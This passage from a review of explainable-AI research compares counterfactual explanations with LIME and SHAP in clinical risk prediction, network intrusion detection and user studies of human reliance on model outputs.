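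SHAP showed which measurements raised a patient's predicted risk and suggested whether to raise or lower them, but gave no target values. For a 63-year-old woman, it ranked high blood pressure first, but the counterfactual search treats that diagnosis as permanent. The counterfactual gave her specific targets, such as a fasting blood sugar of 4.5 mmol/L, down from 6.2, and a body mass index of 25, down from 28.7.

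All seven clinicians surveyed found the targets recommended for one woman reasonable. But the recommendation included lowering her HDL, the "good" cholesterol, from 1.1 to 0.8 mmol/L, although the paper gives the optimal level for women as above 1.3. The method looks for the nearest low-risk patient profile and does not check each change against medical guidelines. For a severely obese man, three of the seven disagreed with the recommendation. Clinicians considered the proposed reduction in his body mass index, from 44.1 to 40, too small to matter. The smallest change that alters a classifier's decision may be much smaller than the change a patient needs.

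The search found counterfactuals for 731 of 734 patients (99.6%), while DiCE found them for only 454 (62%). This difference is weak evidence about the search methods, because DiCE used a different classifier, a random forest, which misclassified about 20% of these patients. The 99.6% also comes from the basic version of the method. The clinicians judged recommendations from a stricter version, which had a smaller low-risk region and found counterfactuals for only 65% of a larger group.

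Such recommendations also do little for missed cases. On the test data, the study's basic classifier put 36% of the high-risk patients in the low-risk region. The search had no changes to recommend to them because it looks for changes that would move a patient into that region. Patients wrongly classified as high-risk would get recommendations, but a repeat test might help them more than a diet. Lenatti and colleagues did not test whether following the recommendations prevented diabetes.

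### Filtering rules for network attacks

Analysts need explanations quickly, and they need rules that apply an explanation to many connections. Galwaduge and Samarabandu designed their diffusion method to meet both needs. The table compares the faster of its two versions with DiCE. Each method generated several corrections per attack connection, and the time shown is the total for all of a connection's corrections.

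| Dataset | Diffusion: valid corrections | Diffusion: seconds | DiCE: valid corrections | DiCE: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 5.0 | 0.92 | 8.6 | 2.14 |
| CIC-DDoS-2019 | 3.9 | 1.65 | 0.04 | 2.80 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 7.7 | 0.54 | 6.8 | 35.93 |

The diffusion method was faster in every case. VCNet, another generative method, took only a few millionths of a second, but it returned a single correction, which changed nearly all 34 features on UNSW-NB15.

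To derive rules, the researchers removed one type of attack from the training data, so the detector had never seen it. They then generated "normal" versions of these attacks and trained a small decision tree to tell the attacks from the generated versions. Each path through the tree becomes a rule. One rule for a denial-of-service attack that uses the directory protocol LDAP combines limits on the protocol number, the total header length, idle times and the counts of two packet flags. When the researchers used ordinary harmless traffic instead of the generated versions, they got one rule with only two general features, the average time between packets and the smallest packet length. They consider the rules based on generated versions more informative because they are more specific to the attack.

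More specific rules are not necessarily more accurate. The corrections show what the detector treats as normal, so rules based on them can reproduce its mistakes. Analysts also couldn't write sensible rules from some of the published corrections, because they describe impossible traffic. For one connection, two of the five examples have a single outgoing packet with a maximum length of zero but a total length of 77,926 bytes.

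The paper's abstract describes the rules as effective at filtering out attacks, but its discussion states that the researchers did not evaluate this. To check, an analyst would have to run each rule on new traffic and count how many attacks it stops and how many harmless connections it blocks. For a rule that suppresses false alarms, the analyst should count how many false alarms it removes and how many attacks it lets through.

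### Whether acting on explanations has reduced errors

The best evidence that people can act on LIME explanations comes from using them to repair a model. In LIME's original evaluation, people without machine learning expertise improved a classifier that sorted texts into "Christianity" and "atheism". Its accuracy on web pages from outside the original dataset was only 57.3%, because it relied on irrelevant words such as those in email headers. The participants read LIME explanations of ten texts at a time and marked words that the classifier should ignore. Accuracy rose over three rounds of deleting words and retraining, and each round took a participant 3.6 minutes on average. The experiment had no group that chose words without seeing explanations, so it does not show how much of the improvement was due to LIME.

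The closest equivalent for counterfactuals is Delzer and Bender's image study. Retraining on relabelled counterfactuals usually helped in that study, but a second network supplied the labels. Neither experiment compared counterfactuals with LIME or SHAP as a guide to repairs.

For analysts and affected people, the evidence is weaker still. The diabetes study measured clinicians' opinions, and the intrusion study measured properties of the corrections. Neither study tracked what happened after someone acted on an explanation. A direct test would give analysts the same alerts with a counterfactual, with feature weights or with no explanation, and then count the attacks and false alarms that their rules let through.

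## User comprehension: what people learn and whether they notice errors

Researchers who want to know whether an explanation helped someone usually measure one or more of four outcomes:

- predicting what the model will do with an input
- noticing that a particular output is wrong
- relying on the model appropriately, which means accepting its right outputs and rejecting its wrong ones
- liking the explanation, or trusting the model more because of it

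A person can be good at predicting what a detector will flag and bad at noticing when it is wrong, or the reverse. Suppose an analyst learns from SHAP weights that the detector tends to flag very short connections. The analyst can then predict that it will flag a monitoring server's brief check, but may still believe the check is an attack. A colleague who recognises the server's address will notice the error without knowing anything about the detector.

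In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) define overreliance as accepting a wrong output and underreliance as rejecting a right one. They report that overreliance is more common in experiments with people and AI.

### Predicting the model's output

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared LIME with a counterfactual method. Their participants were 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another classified people's income from census records. Participants studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and then predicted its output for other inputs. Afterwards they studied the same examples with explanations and tried again. The researchers balanced the network's right and wrong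 predictions, so nobody could score well just by giving the true class.

The counterfactual method, called Decision Boundary, samples inputs around the original, picks the one that changes the class with the fewest edits, and shows the steps that lead to it. The table gives the change in accuracy after the explanations, in percentage points with 95% margins of error. The last two rows regroup the same responses by type of test.

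| Responses | LIME | Decision Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Census records | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Film reviews | +1.0 ± 9.6 | −1.9 ± 13.3 |
| Predicting the output for new inputs | +5.7 ± 9.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 |
| Predicting the output for changed versions of an input | +5.3 ± 10.6 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |

Only LIME's gain on census records is statistically significant, and it does not show that LIME is better than the counterfactual method, because the two methods' margins of error overlap widely. The researchers tested five methods in four groupings, for a total of 20 tests. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in that many tests, and they found two.

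The counterfactual method did not do well when people had to predict the effect of a change, though one might expect it to. This may be because each explanation shows one path across the decision boundary, while the test could change other features. LIME lists five weighted features, so it is more likely to include one that the test changes.

*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) tested counterfactuals on 127 people, using an invented app that classifies drivers as over or under the legal alcohol limit. Participants judged 40 drivers and saw the app's answer after each one. For one group, the answer came with a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit with three drinks instead of four. For another, it came with a causal explanation, for example that John was over the limit because he had four drinks. A control group saw only the answer.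 Everyone then judged 40 more drivers without feedback.

| Measure | Counterfactual | Causal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over both phases (%) | 63.6 | 61.4 | 59.0 |
| Satisfaction score | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust score | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the control group but not significantly more accurate than the causal group, although it was significantly more satisfied and trusting than the causal group. All three groups learned little compared with guessing "over" or "under", which would give 50% accuracy.

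These causal explanations name one feature without assigning it a weight, so the result may not apply to LIME or SHAP. The counterfactuals also contained more information, because they gave a second value for the feature.

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that did include SHAP. In it, 236 people estimated Dutch house prices with help from a random forest. Each group saw SHAP weights, one of two kinds of counterfactual, or no explanation. After 20 houses, they guessed what the model would predict for 20 more. No group guessed significantly better than the others, so neither SHAP nor counterfactuals measurably helped people predict this model.

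### Noticing that an output is wrong

The debugging study by Adebayo and colleagues also asked people to judge networks with planted faults. The 54 participants played quality testers at a company that sells software for recognising animals. They saw photographs of dogs alongside the network's predicted breeds and attribution maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the network for sale. The maps came from three gradient-based methods, not LIME or SHAP. The table shows the median ratings.

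| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants clearly rejected the network trained on wrong labels, but most said they did so because they could see that it predicted the wrong breed. A majority noticed that the maps for the network that relied on the background did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended that network. With Integrated Gradients, the background-reliant network got the same median rating as the network without a planted fault.

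In *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) showed 163 people 24 real misclassifications of images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, mixed with eight correct classifications. Each image came with a similar training image as an explanation, and in half of the cases a box marked the region that mattered most in both images. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the label was correct.

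Most of the errors got average ratings below 2, so people generally noticed them. The exceptions were seven ambiguous images, such as a pot pie decorated with lemon that the network had labelled "lemon". In one of the two sets of images, the highlighting box made the ambiguous errors look less wrong, raising their average rating from 2.83 to 3.04. Kenny and colleagues consider this appropriate, because the label is partly right and the box shows why. The evidence for this effect is weak, since the researchers identified the ambiguous images only after seeing the ratings, and a two-tailed test would not have been significant at the usual 5% level.

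In both studies, people could check the output by looking at the picture. An analyst cannot tell from a row of 41 numbers whether a connection is an attack, so they would have to rely more on the explanation. A counterfactual, LIME or SHAP explanation describes the detector, and it can be just as accurate when the output is wrong as when it is right. The explanation helps the analyst notice an error only if it includes something the analyst knows should not matter.

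### Therapists and laypeople judging stroke patients

*Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) reports the most relevant experiment on reliance. Seven therapists with an average of almost 13 years' experience and ten students with no experience watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. Participants rated how completely each patient made the movement and whether the patient compensated with other parts of the body, for example by leaning sideways. They gave an initial rating, then a final one after seeing a neural network's rating with an explanation.

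In one condition, participants saw a chart that compared the patient's two sides and highlighted three features, such as the range of elbow movement. The researchers chose these features with SHAP, not LIME. In the other condition, participants saw the same chart plus written counterfactuals from DiCE, which could change only features selected with SHAP. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding counterfactuals to SHAP, not the effect of counterfactuals on their own.

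Each participant rated eight cases per condition, including five real errors by a trained network. The table shows what changed when the explanation included counterfactuals.

| Effect of adding counterfactuals | Therapists | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted | 11 fewer of 35 | 28 fewer of 50 |
| Right outputs accepted | 6 fewer of 21 | 4 fewer of 30 |
| Right decisions in total | 5 more of 56 | 24 more of 80 |

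Lee and Chew report that counterfactuals reduced overreliance by 21%. This figure is the total gain of 29 correct decisions out of 136, so it also counts correct outputs that people rejected. People accepted 39 fewer of the 85 wrong outputs, a drop of 46 percentage points. For the therapists alone, the gain in correct decisions was significant only at the 10% level.

People with counterfactuals thus rejected more outputs, both right and wrong, which helps when five of eight outputs are wrong. If they kept accepting and rejecting at the same rates, counterfactuals would increase therapists' correct decisions only if the network was wrong more than about 48% of the time, and laypeople's only if it was wrong more than about 19% of the time. The network's F1 scores in testing were 0.93 for the movement and 0.79 for compensation, so in ordinary use the therapists might have made fewer correct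 decisions with counterfactuals than without them.

The researchers also compared people's ratings before and after they saw a wrong output. With SHAP alone, therapists' F1 score fell by 8.6 points and laypeople's by 18.0. With both SHAP and counterfactuals, the scores fell less, by 2.8 and 14.0 points.

The two results for laypeople are hard to reconcile. They accepted 28 fewer wrong outputs out of 50 with counterfactuals, yet the falls in F1 differ by only four points. This may be because their own first ratings were already better in the counterfactual condition. The counts compare only final decisions, so they would include that difference in the apparent benefit of counterfactuals, whereas the F1 figures account for each person's first rating. The F1 figures are therefore probably the safer guide, and they suggest a more modest benefit.

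Agreement between participants could also mislead anyone who took it as confirmation that they were right. When the network was wrong, SHAP alone raised agreement among laypeople by 8 points, because more of them followed the same wrong output. With counterfactuals, agreement fell by about 15 points.

The counterfactuals took effort to read. Participants spent an average of 75 seconds on each decision with them and 57 seconds without. One therapist said they could be more confusing, and another said they made the assessment more work. Part of the difficulty may come from the format, since the SHAP explanation was a chart and the counterfactuals were text. The experiment had only 17 participants, one exercise and one network, so it supports testing counterfactuals further but not recommending them for clinical use.

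### Why people accept wrong outputs

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking an output against the benefit of getting the answer right, and if checking takes as much effort as doing the task themselves, many accept the output. The researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance in harder mazes but not in easy ones, where people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without explanations. Overreliance also fell when the explanations were easier to check and when people earned more for right answers.

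A security alert is harder to check than a route through a maze, which anyone can follow to see whether it leads out. An analyst can run the detector to confirm that a counterfactual changes the classification, but still has to investigate whether the original connection was an attack. This suggests that explanations would reduce overreliance more if they made that investigation easier, for instance by linking to the server's records.

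Another approach is to give reasons why the model's answer might be wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had laypeople answer science questions and doctors diagnose patients from descriptions of symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time, or 64% in a version that overstated its confidence. After each problem they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses that differed from their own when their trust was low, and 40% otherwise.

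The researchers then used a language model to write one or two reasons against each of the AI's answers. When participants saw these reasons only at times of high trust (above 8), overreliance at those times fell by 10% to 23% and the accuracy of their final decisions rose by 8% to 20%. Showing the reasons every time helped less, and with the overconfident AI it led to worse decisions at times of high trust than showing no reasons. People may stop reading objections that appear with every answer.

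Some of the benefit may come from slowing people down. In the science questions, making people with high trust wait ten seconds before their final decision also reduced overreliance, although they got no new information. Lee and Chew's counterfactuals added 18 seconds to each decision, and that delay may account for some of their benefit. A fair test of an explanation's content would compare the explanation with a pause of equal length.

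These reasons are about the question itself, while LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals describe the model. The nearest equivalent for the monitoring check would be a list of the features with negative SHAP values for "attack". None of these experiments tested whether showing analysts such a list separately makes them more careful.

### More reliance is not always better

The house-price experiment by Röber and colleagues included ordinary counterfactuals, which give a single value for each changed feature, and a newer kind called interval counterfactuals. These give a range within which the changed decision holds, such as a duration of four to six seconds for the monitoring check. Both kinds showed how a house would have to differ for the model to predict a price €50,000 lower.

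When participants could see the model's prediction, those who also saw intervals estimated the true price significantly better than those who saw no explanation. SHAP and ordinary counterfactuals did not significantly improve estimates, but the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another either. In the last part, participants chose for each of 30 houses whether to use the model's estimate or their own. The interval group chose the model's estimate significantly more often than the group without explanations, but the SHAP and counterfactual groups did not. The difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

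Greater reliance probably helped these participants on average, because their own estimates tended to have larger errors. But before choosing, they saw only the house's features and not the model's prediction, so they could not spot a particular bad prediction. The researchers also say they would need to vary the model's accuracy, which they did not do, to tell whether the extra trust was justified.

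When the detector misclassifies an event, relying on it more is harmful by definition. An analyst who trusts the detector more because of an interval will treat more real attacks as attacks, but will also treat more false alarms as attacks. Whether this helps overall depends on how often the detector is right when the analyst would have been wrong. Interval counterfactuals would be clearly better only if they increased acceptance of correct outputs more than incorrect ones, which this experiment could not measure.

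### What people prefer

*Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) reports what 11 clinicians in the Netherlands thought of three kinds of explanation for an invented example: a bar chart of SHAP weights, a counterfactual and a short set of rules. They tended to prefer the SHAP chart because they could take it in at a glance. Two said they already knew this kind of chart and might be biased. Others distrusted its simplicity, and one found it almost "not believable" for complex decisions.

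The clinicians thought that counterfactuals took longer to understand but could give more insight, since they show the effect of a change. They also objected that a change that alters the model's prediction may not alter the patient's health, and that a counterfactual describes a different patient from the one in front of the doctor. About half of the clinicians said, without being asked, that they also wanted to know how the model had been trained and validated.

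These opinions show what busy clinicians might be willing to use, but the interviewees did not have to make decisions with the explanations. Participants in Lee and Chew's experiment did, and they found the system with SHAP alone more useful and less frustrating than the one with counterfactuals. They gave it an average trust score of 74 out of 100, compared with 45 for the system with counterfactuals, although both systems were right about only three of eight cases. When asked directly, eight participants preferred SHAP alone, eight preferred the system with counterfactuals, and one had no preference. Participants accepted more wrong outputs when they used the system with SHAP alone.

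Lee and Chew suggest that the lower trust score was better calibrated because it was closer to the network's accuracy of 37.5%. This comparison is doubtful, since a trust score does not estimate how often the network is right. Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them anticipate the model's output. A developer who asks users whether they prefer LIME, SHAP or counterfactuals may therefore choose the method that helps those users least.

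### Language models in place of participants

User studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried replacing the participants with language models. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, repeated adapted versions of five human studies with 14 multimodal language models, which can also process images. They checked whether each model ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. The average rank correlation over all models and studies was 0.65.

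One of the five was the alcohol-limit experiment. The researchers replaced the app's formula with invented data because the models probably knew the formula. Eight of the 14 models reproduced the human order, with counterfactuals first, causal explanations second and no explanation last. But Warren and colleagues had found no significant difference between counterfactual and causal explanations, so the order of those two may be due to chance.

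Two of the other human studies tested feature attributions. In a study by Bhattacharya and colleagues, 70 healthcare professionals tried to improve a classifier by changing its training data. They did best when given both SHAP-based explanations and information about the data, and worst when given only SHAP-based explanations and decision rules. In a study by Valerie Chen and colleagues, people classified census records most accurately when the AI's advice came with similar examples, less accurately without any AI, and least accurately when the advice came with highlighted features.

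The models were less useful as substitutes for human participants when they could do the task well without help. On a text classification task, they were so accurate alone that explanations could make little difference. This is a serious problem for research on misclassifications because a model that can detect an error without an explanation cannot be used to test whether the explanation would help an analyst who missed the error. Even when the models' average results fall in the same order as people's, they do not show how many wrong outputs people would accept. Kenny and colleagues recommend using the models to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests.

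### Few studies separate right and wrong outputs

Warren and colleagues cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, of which only 21% included any user testing. Even fewer studies test users on misclassified cases and report those results separately. The table lists how the experiments described here handled wrong outputs.

| Study | Wrong outputs | Separate results for them |
|---|---|---|
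| Hase and Bansal | Half of the cases | Not in the main results |
| Warren and colleagues | None, since the app's answer counted as correct | Does not apply |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Depended on the planted fault | No, people rated whole networks |
| Kenny and colleagues (photographs) | 24 of 32 | Yes |
| Lee and Chew | 5 of 8 | Yes |
| Röber and colleagues (house prices) | Does not apply, since prices have no classes | Does not apply |
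| Srinivasan and Thomason | 29% or 36%, simulated | Yes |

Three of these studies compare a counterfactual method with LIME or SHAP. Of the three, only Lee and Chew's study gives separate results for real misclassifications. Its participants always saw SHAP, so the study cannot show whether people given only a counterfactual notice more errors than people given only feature weights.

Realistic error rates would make such a comparison difficult. With the alert classifier that Kalakoti and colleagues studied, a participant would see only about one error in every 270 alerts. Researchers therefore have to show errors more often than they occur, which rewards people who are suspicious of everything. If researchers report how many correct and how many incorrect outputs people accepted, readers can work out what the same behaviour would lead to at their own classifier's error rate.
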